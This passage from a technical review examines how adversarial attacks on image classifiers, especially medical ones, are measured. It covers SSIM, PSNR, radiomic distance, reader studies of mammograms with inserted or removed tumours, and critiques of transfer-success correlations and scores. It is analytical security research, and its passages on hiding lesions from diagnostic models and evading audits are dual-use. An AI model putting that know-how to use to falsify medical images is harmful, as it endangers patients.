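SSIM can also fail badly. In an example from Sharif and colleagues, a horse photograph scored only 0.36 against its original after a slight geometric shift. In another, photographs of two different animals scored 0.89 against each other, but a noisy copy of one scored 0.77 against its original. *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024) reports that both PSNR and SSIM usually disagree with human readers on medical images. *M3-Score* cites evidence that both metrics underestimate blurring.

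One alternative is LPIPS, which compares the two images' activations inside a trained neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it in place of a pixel budget. LPIPS matches human judgement better than PSNR or SSIM on everyday photographs, but its network was trained on such photographs, so it is less trustworthy on scans. It is also an odd way to measure visibility, since adversarial examples exist because networks react to changes people can't see.

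### Comparing attacks at equal size

One attack can transfer better than another simply because it changes the image more. Researchers usually account for this by comparing attacks at a few fixed thresholds, but Petrov and Hospedales (2019) argue in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that this is also unfair, because attacks work at such different scales. On one sample image, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that works, first succeeded at a normalized mean squared error of 0.000008. An attack that reduces the contrast needed 0.095, about 12,000 times as much, so no single threshold suits both.

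Their procedure separates the search for a perturbation from the choice of its size:

1. Run the attack at high strength, ignoring visibility, until it fools the surrogate on nearly every image.
2. Choose a clipping range, and move any value that differs from the original by more than this back to the limit. The ranges went from 0 to 150 levels in steps of 5.
3. Round every value to a whole number, as saving the image would, and test the result on the other models.

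For example, if the attack moves a value from 120 to 190.6, a range of 10 limits it to 130, while a range of 100 allows 190.6, which rounds to 191.

Petrov and Hospedales applied this to the single-step attack, its iterative version and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes a confident error. The models were VGG16, VGG19, Inception V3, Xception and Inception ResNet V2, and one ensemble from each of the two families. The 496 test photographs came from five ImageNet classes, and all five models classified them all correctly with at least 98% confidence. They wanted images far from the decision boundary, so that random changes would rarely fool a model.

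The example images in the paper show why one threshold isn't enough. At a range of 10 levels, all three attacks had average success rates of 48% or 49%. At 20 levels, the iterative attack reached 70%, compared with 63% for the single-step attack and 62% for Carlini–Wagner. At 70 levels, the three were again within two points of each other. A paper that tested at only one of these ranges could have reported either a tie or a clear lead for the iterative attack, depending on the range. These averages include the surrogate, so they overstate transfer.

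Petrov and Hospedales then replotted the results against the average SSIM at each range. The curves were consistent with the earlier ones, though the differences between models became more pronounced. This consistency is expected because clipping a strong attack leaves most pixels changed by similar amounts, so the largest pixel change mostly determines the other measures. They still recommend SSIM and say it would differ more for attacks on single pixels or small regions. That is plausible, but the three attacks they tested all spread their changes over the whole image.

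Another drawback of clipping is that an attacker limited to 10 levels would look for the best change within 10 levels, whereas this procedure cuts down a change designed for a much larger limit. Clipping probably weakens the Carlini–Wagner attack most, because it removes the fine differences between pixels that the attack computed.

### Radiomic plausibility

A change that nobody can see may still alter an image's statistics, including the radiomic features of a scan. These are numbers that software computes using fixed formulas, without training. Some describe the brightness values as a whole, such as their average or entropy. Others describe texture, such as a grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which counts how often a pixel of one shade lies next to a pixel of another.

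Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, use these features to compare two sets of images. They compute 464 features per image, some of them after filters that separate coarse patterns from fine ones, and rescale each feature by its average and spread in the reference set. They then summarize each set by the features' averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, and calculate

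$$d_F = \sqrt{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)}, \qquad \mathrm{FRD} = \log d_F .$$

With one feature, $d_F^2$ is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the reference set has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacked set has 0.5 and 1.2, then $d_F$ is 0.54 and the FRD is −0.62.

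Konz and colleagues used the single-step attack on classifiers for seven kinds of scan, including brain MRI, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. The FRD between the attacked images and the clean training images rose in almost every case, often at a budget of just 1 level in 255, although the changes were practically invisible. For this kind of noise, keeping the FRD low is therefore a stricter requirement than keeping the changes invisible. The experiment did not include random noise as a control. Random noise would probably raise the FRD too, so a rise suggests that the texture has been disturbed, but not necessarily by an attack.

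*On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging* (Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether an attack can succeed while keeping the Fréchet radiomic distance (FRD) small. The attack builds perturbations with the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. A particle swarm search chooses the waves by moving many candidate solutions step by step towards the best ones found so far. The search optimises for both a low FRD and a large effect on the classifier, and it needs no gradients.

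With the FRD limited to 0.05, perturbations that preserved the radiomic features consistently had too little effect on the classifier to matter. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that radiomic realism sets an "intrinsic feasibility boundary" on attacks.

Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because a failed search doesn't show that there was nothing to find. Searches without gradients often struggle when there are many values to choose, and a transfer attacker could use a surrogate's gradients. Later attacks have also shown proposed defences to be weaker than originally reported, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 such defences in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

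The limit of 0.05 allows a $d_F$ of up to 1.05 if the formula includes the natural logarithm, but only up to 0.05 if it doesn't. Values are also comparable only when they are computed with the same reference set, so a hospital couldn't simply adopt 0.05 as a safety threshold for its own scans.

### A change the size of a lesion

PSNR and SSIM average over the whole image, but a diagnosis may depend on a tiny part of it. Suppose a greyscale chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels shows a nodule that covers 10 by 10 pixels and is 20 levels brighter than the lung around it. An attacker who darkens the nodule to match the lung changes 0.2% of the image, with an RMSE of 0.89 and a PSNR of 49.1 dB. Noise that moves every pixel by 2 levels would be hardly visible but has a lower PSNR, 42.1 dB, so by this measure it is a larger change than erasing the nodule.

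SSIM does no better, because with windows of 11 by 11 pixels, only 0.9% touch the nodule, and the image would score 0.991 even if SSIM fell to zero in all of those windows. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), a review of work on retinal photographs, also warns that SSIM may not be sensitive enough to medically important local changes. The largest pixel change, 20 levels, would exceed a budget of 16, but a nodule only 15 levels brighter than the lung could disappear within that budget.

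Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, derive a general rule for this dilution. Their subject is software that speeds up MRI by filling in missing measurements, which can erase a lesion by accident. If the lesion takes up a fraction $f$ of the scan, and erasing it makes the squared error there $r$ times the error elsewhere, the PSNR falls by

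$$|\Delta\mathrm{PSNR}| = 10\log_{10}\big(1+f(r-1)\big).$$

They estimate a fall of about 0.03 dB for a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres. This figure follows from how averages are calculated and doesn't measure how often such software erases lesions. Researchers have little evidence on that, since only 18 of the 263 studies in the review recorded both an image-quality score and a human reader's assessment of the same data.

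The standard remedy is to calculate the same measures within a region of interest, as *Standardized Images and Evaluation Metrics for Tomography* (2026) recommends. Inside the nodule, the RMSE is 20 and the PSNR is 22.1 dB. But someone has to mark the region first, and an attacker who paints a false nodule onto healthy lung may choose an unmarked area. Reporting the worst window along with the average would help in both cases.

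### Whether anyone looks

Doctors may catch an attack more easily when the change to the image is invisible. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that invisible noise leaves the evidence of disease intact. If the model reports a healthy breast but the mammogram plainly shows a tumour, a radiologist who looks at the image can see that the model is wrong. If the attacker has removed the tumour from the image, the radiologist may make the same mistake as the model.

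Zhou and colleagues trained a generative network to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and remove it from diseased ones. The altered images fooled a diagnostic model in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. The rate was 95.5% (42 of 44) for cancers and 65.5% for healthy cases.

Five breast-imaging specialists then tried to distinguish real images from altered ones in a set with equal numbers of each. After studying 100 originals paired with their altered versions, they repeated the test with new images.

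| Reader (years of experience) | Real images recognized, before | Altered images spotted, before | Real images recognized, after | Altered images spotted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 94% | 29% | 85% | 30% |
| 2 (13) | 65% | 51% | 49% | 65% |
| 3 (12) | 100% | 35% | 97% | 51% |
| 4 (7) | 94% | 71% | 95% | 70% |
| 5 (under 1) | 61% | 44% | 65% | 27% |

The share of altered images a reader spots can mislead on its own. Reader 5 at first spotted 44% of them but also took 39% of the real images for altered ones, which is close to guessing. After the training, reader 2 spotted more altered images but rejected more real ones, and that reader's overall accuracy went from 58% to 57%. Only reader 3's accuracy clearly improved, from 67% to 75%.

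Radiologists in a clinic would probably do worse, because they have little reason to suspect any given image. The effect of resolution differed between experiments. The two readers who also saw lower-resolution versions were more accurate on those, but in another experiment, reported by the trade publication Health Imaging, radiologists could detect altered mammograms only at the higher resolution. The quality of the forgeries at each resolution may explain the difference.

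Zhou and colleagues didn't ask their readers for a diagnosis, so neither detection rate measures how often an altered image would lead to a wrong one. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* had ten radiologists diagnose the same 720 mammography exams, with each exam blurred to a different degree for each radiologist. A similar study of adversarial changes would directly measure their effect on diagnosis.

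Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. They note that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. In some systems nobody looks at the image, and there they treat the attacker as free to submit anything.

An insurer might check skin photographs automatically, with no person looking at them. An attacker could then use the conspicuous stickers that Finlayson and colleagues tested, which fooled their skin classifier far more often than the transferred noise did. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle attack is still easier to deny and may take longer to discover, so a fraudster who expects an audit might prefer faint noise. Without an audit, software that checks the image's texture or the patient's identity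 would restrict the attacker more than any limit based on human eyesight.

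## Whether success rate and perturbation size are independent

If larger perturbations reliably fooled more models, success rate and perturbation size would largely measure the same thing. Two studies reached opposite conclusions on this. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between the two on medical images. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021, revised 2023) found that size accounted for most of the difference between attacks on everyday photographs.

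### 3,500 tests on medical images

Curl and colleagues used four public datasets. PathMNIST has nine types of tissue from colon slides, DermaMNIST has seven kinds of skin lesion, RetinaMNIST has five classes of retinal image, and CheXpert has 14 labels for chest X-rays. They tested four convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3), which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and three vision transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin), which can relate distant parts of an image directly.

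The seven attacks were the single-step attack, five iterative attacks (two plain, two with forms of momentum, and VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients from points near the image) and an ensemble attack. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels out of 255. Each adversarial example was tested on every model in the surrogate's family, including the surrogate itself, but on none in the other family, which makes 16 convolutional pairs and 9 transformer pairs. Across four datasets, seven attacks and five budgets, the 25 pairs give 3,500 configurations, of which 980 are white-box.

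The table below shows the average success rates. Ranges in the first two rows are across the five budgets, and ranges in the third row are across the model pairs.

| | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, by budget | 93.1–94.1% | 99.5–100% |
| Transfer, by budget | 75.5–79.0% | 91.4–92.8% |
| Transfer, by model pair | 72.0–82.4% | 91.1–93.4% |
| Transfer, CheXpert only | 52.8% | 100% |

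For each configuration, Curl and colleagues also measured the average SSIM, PSNR and L2 distance between the original and altered images, then calculated how each correlated with success rate. A Pearson correlation of 1 or −1 means that two measures have a perfect linear relation, and 0 means they have none.

| Measures | Convolutional | Transformers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and SSIM | −0.17 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
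| Success and PSNR | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Success and L2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| SSIM and PSNR | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| SSIM and L2 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| PSNR and L2 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

The strongest overall correlation with success, −0.11, accounts for about 1% of the variation. Spearman correlations, which use ranks and so also detect curved relations, were equally weak.

Their argument runs roughly like this:

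1. The success rate hardly correlates with any measure of size, in either family or on any dataset.
2. Making the budget sixteen times larger barely raises the success rate.
3. Success and size are therefore separate properties of an attack, and size doesn't predict success.
4. Two attacks with the same success rate can therefore differ greatly in how much they change the image.
5. An assessment of risk therefore needs several measures.

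Curl and colleagues measured the numbers in the first two steps. Whether those numbers support the third step depends on what the success rate measured.

### Networks that may not have learned the task

Curl and colleagues write that all seven models started from ImageNet weights and ran "without fine-tuning". An ImageNet network has 1,000 outputs, such as "goldfish", and none of them is a diagnosis. Something has to turn those outputs into one of seven skin lesions, and the paper doesn't describe it. There are at least three possibilities:

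- **A new final layer with random weights.** The network would be guessing. With $K$ classes, such a network is wrong on a share $1 - 1/K$ of images, averaged over many random layers.
- **The original 1,000 outputs.** If the test compared output numbers with label numbers, nearly every answer would be wrong, because lesion number 1 would count as correct only if the network answered "goldfish".
- **A new final layer trained on medical images.** Some researchers would still call this "without fine-tuning", because the rest of the network stays fixed. The diagnoses would then be real ones.

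The code that Curl and colleagues posted on the Open Science Framework should settle the matter. Clean error would nearly settle it too, but they don't report it. Their success rate is the share of all test images misclassified after the attack, old errors included. (Accuracy under attack, which they list as another metric, is then just 100% minus the success rate.)

Even properly trained networks make many mistakes on these datasets. *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the current versions of three of them, reports the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on each. The table compares the ResNet-50's errors with those from guessing.

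| Dataset | Classes | Trained ResNet-50, wrong before any attack | Guesser, wrong before any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 9 | 10.8% | 88.9% |
| DermaMNIST | 7 | 26.9% | 85.7% |
| RetinaMNIST | 5 | 48.9% | 80.0% |

How to interpret the small rise from 75.5% to 79.0% depends on the convolutional networks' error rate before the attack. Suppose the attack corrected none of their existing errors. If they misclassified 10% of images before the attack, it overturned 73% of their correct answers at the smallest perturbation budget and 77% at the largest, so size made little difference. If they misclassified 75% of images beforehand, it overturned 2% of their correct answers at the smallest budget and 16% at the largest, an eightfold increase.

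Yang and colleagues also describe RetinaMNIST differently. Curl and colleagues list it as greyscale optical coherence tomography, a cross-sectional scan of the retina's layers. According to Yang and colleagues, it consists of 1,600 colour photographs of the back of the eye, with five grades of diabetic retinopathy. The same collection has a separate tomography dataset, but that one has four classes, so Curl and colleagues probably used the photographs and described them wrongly. A wrong description alone would hardly affect the correlations.

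### Signs of old errors

Some patterns in the results would be easy to explain if most of the errors had existed before the attack. For example, the choice of attack made almost no difference to transfer. Averaged over the other variables, the six attacks that use a single surrogate all scored between 80.5% and 81.4%. On ImageNet, by contrast, momentum and other refinements change transfer a great deal, as Dong and colleagues found in 2017.

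The choice of surrogate made little difference either. Inception-v3 misclassified 81.2% to 82.4% of the transferred images whichever convolutional network served as the surrogate, and ResNet-50 misclassified 72.0% to 73.5%. Transfer normally depends on how similar the surrogate and target are. Here the success rate varied with the target but hardly with the surrogate, the attack or the budget, so it looks more like a property of the target.

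The success rates are also about what guessing would produce. The convolutional networks' transfer average lies between 75.5% and 79.0%, and CheXpert's rate is only 52.8%, so the other three datasets must average between 83% and 88%, where guessing would give 85%.

The results can't support a claim about transfer until someone subtracts the clean error, but none of this proves that the networks were guessing. A particular random layer can do much better or worse than the average one, and trained but very fragile networks could also produce high, flat success rates.

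Curl and colleagues treat CheXpert as an anomaly because transfer there was very low between convolutional networks and complete between transformers. In the longer version of their paper, they suggest that convolutional networks may learn model-specific boundaries for multi-label tasks, while transformers converge on similar ones. That explanation requires the networks to have learned the task, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of fine-tuning.

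The anomaly may also depend on the rule for counting an X-ray as misclassified, which Curl and colleagues don't specify. A model that flipped a coin for each of the 14 labels would get 50% of the labels wrong, but at least one label wrong on 99.99% of the images. If the same rule was applied to both families, it can't explain the gap on its own, but readers still need to know the rule to interpret the 52.8% and 100% figures.

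The ensemble attack seems to be an exception to the flat results, with a success rate of 92.3% in transfer and 93.4% in the white-box tests. Curl and colleagues conclude that combining gradients from several surrogates is the most effective strategy. However, they describe the attack as using all the surrogates in a family, and the targets are those same models. If they didn't leave the target out of the ensemble, every test of this attack was partly white-box.

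The figures fit that reading, under which the attack would produce the same images whichever model was nominally the surrogate. The white-box and transfer averages would differ only because transformers make up three of the seven white-box pairs but six of the 18 transfer pairs. Success rates of 100% on transformers and 88.5% on convolutional networks would give the reported averages of 93.4% for white-box pairs and 92.3% for transfer pairs.

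### Ceilings and pooled pairs

Even with trained networks and no old errors, the correlations could be misleading, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and many of the configurations were at or near that limit. On CheXpert, the transformers averaged 100% in both white-box and transfer tests, so practically all of those 315 configurations, a quarter of the transformer total, had the same success rate. A success rate that doesn't vary can't correlate with perturbation size. The white-box tests, which make up 28% of the whole set, averaged above 93% at every budget.

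Pooling different pairs of models also weakens a correlation. Suppose an attack transfers to an easy target and a hard one at the five budgets in the study:

| Budget | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the easy target | 90% | 91% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Success on the hard target | 50% | 52% | 54% | 56% | 58% |

For each target alone, the correlation between budget and success is 0.93. Across all ten results it is 0.10, because the gap between the targets is far larger than the effect of the budget. Curl and colleagues pooled results from 25 pairs of models, seven attacks and four datasets. They also calculated the correlation with SSIM separately for each dataset and found values between −0.125 and 0.038, but each value still combines results from different models and attacks. A better analysis would calculate the correlation within each combination of surrogate,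 target, attack and dataset, or fit a regression with a separate baseline for each combination.

Ceiling effects and pre-existing errors can explain why the average success rate stayed flat as the budget grew. Pooling is not an explanation because each average covers the same pairs. The rate could also stay flat if the attack didn't use the extra budget, but SSIM and PSNR fell as the budget grew, so the changes to the images did get larger.

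### Correlations that hold by construction

Curl and colleagues treat the strong correlations among SSIM, PSNR and L2 distance as a finding, which they call metric coupling. But all their images had the same size and range of values, so PSNR can be calculated directly from L2 distance. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) calls PSNR basically an L2 measure.

The Spearman correlation between PSNR and L2 distance was therefore −1.0000 in both families. The Pearson correlation was weaker, at −0.92, because the relation is not linear. Since the two measures give opposite rankings, a rank correlation with one must be the negative of the rank correlation with the other. For the convolutional networks, success had a rank correlation of −0.0409 with PSNR and 0.0409 with L2 distance. The paper presents these as two results, but the second follows from the first.

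SSIM isn't tied to L2 distance in this way, so its strong correlation with the other two measures is a real but unsurprising result. All seven attacks spread their changes across the image, and the budget varied sixteenfold, so perturbation size affected SSIM far more than anything else did. The correlation would probably be weaker with a fixed budget or with attacks on small regions.

### Chen and colleagues' three experiments

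Chen and colleagues kept the budget fixed at 16 levels and varied the L2 distance within it. They used networks trained on ImageNet, so misclassification had its usual meaning. Their seven attacks all follow the surrogate's gradient but use different optimization algorithms, including plain gradient descent, two forms of momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each pixel value. They used four surrogates, nine other models as targets, three of which were adversarially trained, and 1,000 photographs, minus any that the surrogate misclassified. The success rate was the average error rate of the nine targets. It included errors the targets made even without an attack, but these were the same for every attack on a given surrogate and so couldn't create differences between attacks.

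In the first experiment, every attack ran until it reached the same loss on the surrogate. The Adam family had the largest perturbations, measured by RMSE, and the best transfer, while the momentum methods ranked last on both. The two rankings differed only in the order of plain gradient descent and one other algorithm, and the trend was the same for all four surrogates.

A ranking like this might reflect some other difference between the algorithms, so in the second experiment Chen and colleagues changed the perturbation size directly. They added a term to the attack's objective that rewarded a larger L2 distance, and again stopped at the same surrogate loss. Transfer improved for every attack and every surrogate.

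In the third experiment, each attack stopped when the RMSE reached 15. Almost all attacks on a given surrogate then transferred about equally well.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several well-known methods transfer better partly because they change the image more. With a budget of 16, projected gradient descent typically had an RMSE of about 7, because it moved many pixels only slightly. Its momentum versions had an RMSE of about 12. The single-step attack has an RMSE of about 16, because it moves every value to the limit. This helps explain why the cruder single-step attack can transfer better than an iterative one.

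These experiments are stronger evidence about size than a pooled correlation, because two of them varied or fixed the perturbation size while keeping the surrogate the same. Their results agree with the strong L2 correlation that Mao and colleagues found on commercial services. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) supports this too, since its attacks limited by their largest pixel change transferred better than those limited by L1 or L2 distance and also produced images with lower SSIM.

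The third experiment's result may not hold for smaller perturbations, however. With a budget of 16, an RMSE of 15 means the average squared change is 225 out of a possible 256. Nearly all the pixels must be close to the limit, so the perturbations can differ little except in which pixels go up and which go down. All the attacks took those directions from the same surrogate's gradients. At an RMSE of 7, where attacks can also differ in which pixels they change, the algorithms might have differed more. Chen and colleagues also had no noise control, so larger perturbations may have transferred better partly because they did more general damage to the image.

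### Newer attacks of similar size

The near-equality at a fixed RMSE doesn't extend to attacks that get their gradients in different ways. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven attacks made on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 levels. The table lists four of them, with the approximate RMSE implied by the average PSNR. The success rates are averages over seven targets and the surrogate.

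| Attack | Success rate | PSNR | Approximate RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 32.0% | 28.6 dB | 9.5 |
| Momentum | 42.9% | 26.9 dB | 11.5 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 28.1 dB | 10.0 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 26.2 dB | 12.5 |

MDCSMEF, which samples gradients around the image and adapts the step for each pixel value, made changes only slightly larger than those of projected gradient descent but succeeded two and a half times as often. It also succeeded more often than the momentum attack, with smaller changes. Across all the attacks, the correlation between success rate and PSNR is about −0.25, which is weak and comes from only seven points. At a fixed budget, then, L2 distance does little to predict which modern attack will transfer best.

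Dai and colleagues also ran roughly the reverse of Chen and colleagues' second experiment, adding a penalty so that the attack would push fewer pixels to the limit. For the momentum attack, this cut the RMSE from about 11.5 to 8.6, while the success rate rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. Some of the extra perturbation size that comes with momentum was evidently not helping the attack succeed.

The two results are compatible because success depends on both the size of the perturbation and how the attack uses it. Chen and colleagues raised the success rate by increasing the perturbation while still following the surrogate's gradient. Dai and colleagues removed changes that contributed little, without lowering the success rate.

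### Medical classifiers trained for their task

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues used medical images, which neither Chen and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues did, and trained their networks for each medical task. They increased the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.06 and measured the target's AUC, with shuffled perturbations as a control.

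The table shows transferred attacks using projected gradient descent. In each row the surrogate and the target had the same training data.

| Task | Surrogate → target | No attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.06 | Shuffled, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Inception-v3 → Inception-v3 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Retina | DenseNet-121 → Inception-v3 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Chest X-ray | DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-121 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
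| Chest X-ray | Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Tissue slides | DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-121 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Tissue slides | DenseNet-121 → Inception-v3 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

A larger perturbation budget did more damage in every row, and far more in four of the six. The shuffled perturbations had little effect, so general degradation of the image can't explain the damage. The choice of surrogate also made a large difference, unlike in the tests by Curl and colleagues. These results are the best available evidence that success rate and perturbation size are related in medical imaging, though they come from older networks and basic attacks.

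Success rate varies nonlinearly with perturbation size, and in some cases a larger perturbation lowers it. When Bortsova and colleagues used the single-step attack between two Inception-v3 networks on retinal images, the AUC fell from 0.40 to 0.24 as the perturbation budget rose from 0.01 to 0.03, then rose to 0.30 at 0.06. The larger step presumably went too far in the direction the gradient indicated.

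Other curves flatten because the attack stops using its budget. In the second row of the table, doubling the budget from 0.03 to 0.06 lowered the AUC only from 0.52 to 0.49, but the average SSIM of the attacked images also hardly moved, from 0.93 to 0.92. Because the images barely changed any further, plotting success against the budget would misleadingly suggest that perturbation size had stopped mattering.

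### Reporting both measures, and the missing composite

The recommendation to report perturbation size alongside success rate still holds, even though the claim that they are independent does not hold up. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, that L2 distance affects transfer, and for that reason they also recommend that papers report it.

Whether two measures are correlated is a poor test of whether the second is worth reporting. The length of an image's file name has no correlation with attack success, but nobody would report it. Even if success rose with perturbation size for every attack, a hospital would still want to know whether an 80% success rate required faint grain or obvious speckle. Step 4 of the argument by Curl and colleagues requires only that two attacks have equal success and different distortion. Their data contain many such pairs, as would data with a strong correlation.

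Curl and colleagues say their future work will focus on a composite metric of success, perceptual quality and perturbation size. Their April 2026 study gives no formula for it, and no paper defining one seems to have appeared by early December. The publication list of Dibbo, the corresponding author, doesn't include such a paper, but it also omits the April study.

The correlations in that study show that such a score could count perturbation size more than once. An equal average of success, SSIM, PSNR and L2 distance, each rescaled to 0–1, would give size three quarters of the weight, and PSNR and L2 distance always rank images of the same format identically. Using only one of those two would avoid the double counting. Someone would still have to decide how many points of success a given amount of distortion is worth, which depends on whether anyone will look at the image.

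## The distortion a transferred attack needs

A researcher can measure how much distortion each successful attack needs, instead of trading success off against distortion. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, built a transfer score on this idea.

One objection to the success rate is that it rewards surrogates that are hard to fool. Suppose a surrogate fails only after changes averaging 12 levels, while the target fails after 3 levels in almost any sensible direction. An attack that continues until the surrogate fails will fool the target nearly every time, but it will have changed each image four times as much as necessary. If the two models swap roles, the attack stops after 3 levels and rarely fools the target, even if its direction was exactly right.

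The objection is weaker for attacks with a fixed budget, because their distortion can't exceed the limit even with a robust surrogate. But Chen and colleagues showed that attacks with the same budget can still differ a lot in L2 distance.

### From a direction to a score

Maho and colleagues keep only the direction of the perturbation. They run a transfer attack on the surrogate, subtract the original image from the result, and rescale the difference so that its RMSE (the typical change per pixel value) is exactly 1 level out of 255. Call this direction $u$. They then look for the smallest multiple of $u$ that fools the target:

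$$d = \min\{\delta \ge 0 : f_t(x + \delta u) \neq y\}$$

Because $u$ has an RMSE of 1, $d$ is the RMSE of the finished adversarial example. Doing this for all $n$ test images gives a curve of success against distortion:

$$P(D) = \text{share of images with } d \le D$$

Such curves were not new. Liu and colleagues had plotted one in 2016 for attacks transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, in which every image eventually fooled the target but the hardest needed an RMSE of about 81 levels. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) plotted them for white-box attacks. Maho and colleagues added two reference curves for the same target, one from a white-box attack ($wb$) and one from a query-based attack ($q$). Their score measures where the transferred attack ($tr$) falls between them:

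$$T = \frac{\int_0^\infty \big(P_{tr}(D) - P_{q}(D)\big)\,dD}{\int_0^\infty \big(P_{wb}(D) - P_{q}(D)\big)\,dD} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(d_{tr}(j) - d_{q}(j)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(d_{wb}(j) - d_{q}(j)\big)}$$

In the second form, $d(1)$ is an attack's smallest distortion, $d(2)$ its next smallest, and so on. A transferred attack scores 1 if it needs as little distortion as the white-box attack, 0 if it needs as much as the query-based attack, and below 0 if it needs more.

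The sorting comes from the curves and makes no difference to the sums. The score therefore depends only on each attack's average distortion.

### Three images and three surrogates

The table shows invented distortions for three images, with three possible surrogates.

| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Query-based | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 0 |
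| Transferred from surrogate A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Transferred from surrogate B | 7 | 8 | 10 | 25 | −0.20 |
| Transferred from surrogate C | 1 | 1 | 23 | 25 | −0.20 |

For surrogate A, the calculation is (15 − 21) / (1 − 21) = 0.30. For surrogates B and C, it is (25 − 21) / (1 − 21) = −0.20.

If these are photographs of melanomas, surrogate C is the most dangerous of the three. It lets an attacker hide two of the three cancers with changes of about 1 level, while the query-based attack needs at least 5 levels for any of them. Yet C scores worse than A and the same as B, which needs at least 7 levels for every image, because the large change C needs for the third image outweighs the small changes it needs for the other two.

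A real attacker can often test the altered images on several of their own models and leave out the one that is hard to transfer. A negative score therefore doesn't show that a target is safe from transferred attacks.

Surrogate C's score depends heavily on how the distortions are combined. Capping each distortion at 10 levels would raise C's score from −0.20 to 0.45 and leave the scores of A and B unchanged. Using medians instead of averages would raise C's score to 0.90, but that score would not reflect how hard the third image is.

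*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) caps the distortion in a similar score for white-box attacks. The cap is the distortion at which the best attack has fooled the model on every image, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. This cap would not suit transfer, because in the example it would be 0.5 levels and all three surrogates would score 0. A better cap would be the distortion at which a person or a software check would notice the change.

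Any single number loses information about the curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that an area score doesn't show whether a model resists small perturbations or large ones. Success at one fixed distortion is no better as a summary, because curves can cross. They ranked 20 defended models for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at a range of L2 distances, and 17 of the models moved by at least five places. These were white-box tests, but the curves of two surrogates can cross in the same way, as in the example, where C beats A at 2 levels and A beats C at 7.

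### Scores for 48 models

Maho and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet models, one of them adversarially trained, on 100 photographs that every model classified correctly. They took perturbation directions from three transfer attacks. DI transforms the image while calculating gradients, TAIG combines transformations with other changes to the gradient, and DWP attacks pruned copies of the surrogate. For each target, they excluded surrogates from the target's own architecture family, leaving about 45 candidates.

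The white-box reference was the best of four attacks on each image. The query-based reference was the best of three attacks that use only the target's predicted label, with 2,000 queries each. On one target, a small CoaT-Lite, half the white-box attacks succeeded within 0.19 levels, while the query-based attacks needed 9.7 levels for the same success rate. If the averages were close to these medians, a score of −0.16 on this target would mean a distortion of about 11 levels, and a score of 0.52 would mean about 5 levels.

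The table gives the average scores for several ways of choosing one surrogate.

| How the attacker chooses the surrogate | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| Highest success rate | −0.21 | −0.24 | −1.14 |
| Most similar to the target | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| Least distortion on the attacker's other models | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Similarity and distortion combined (FiT) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
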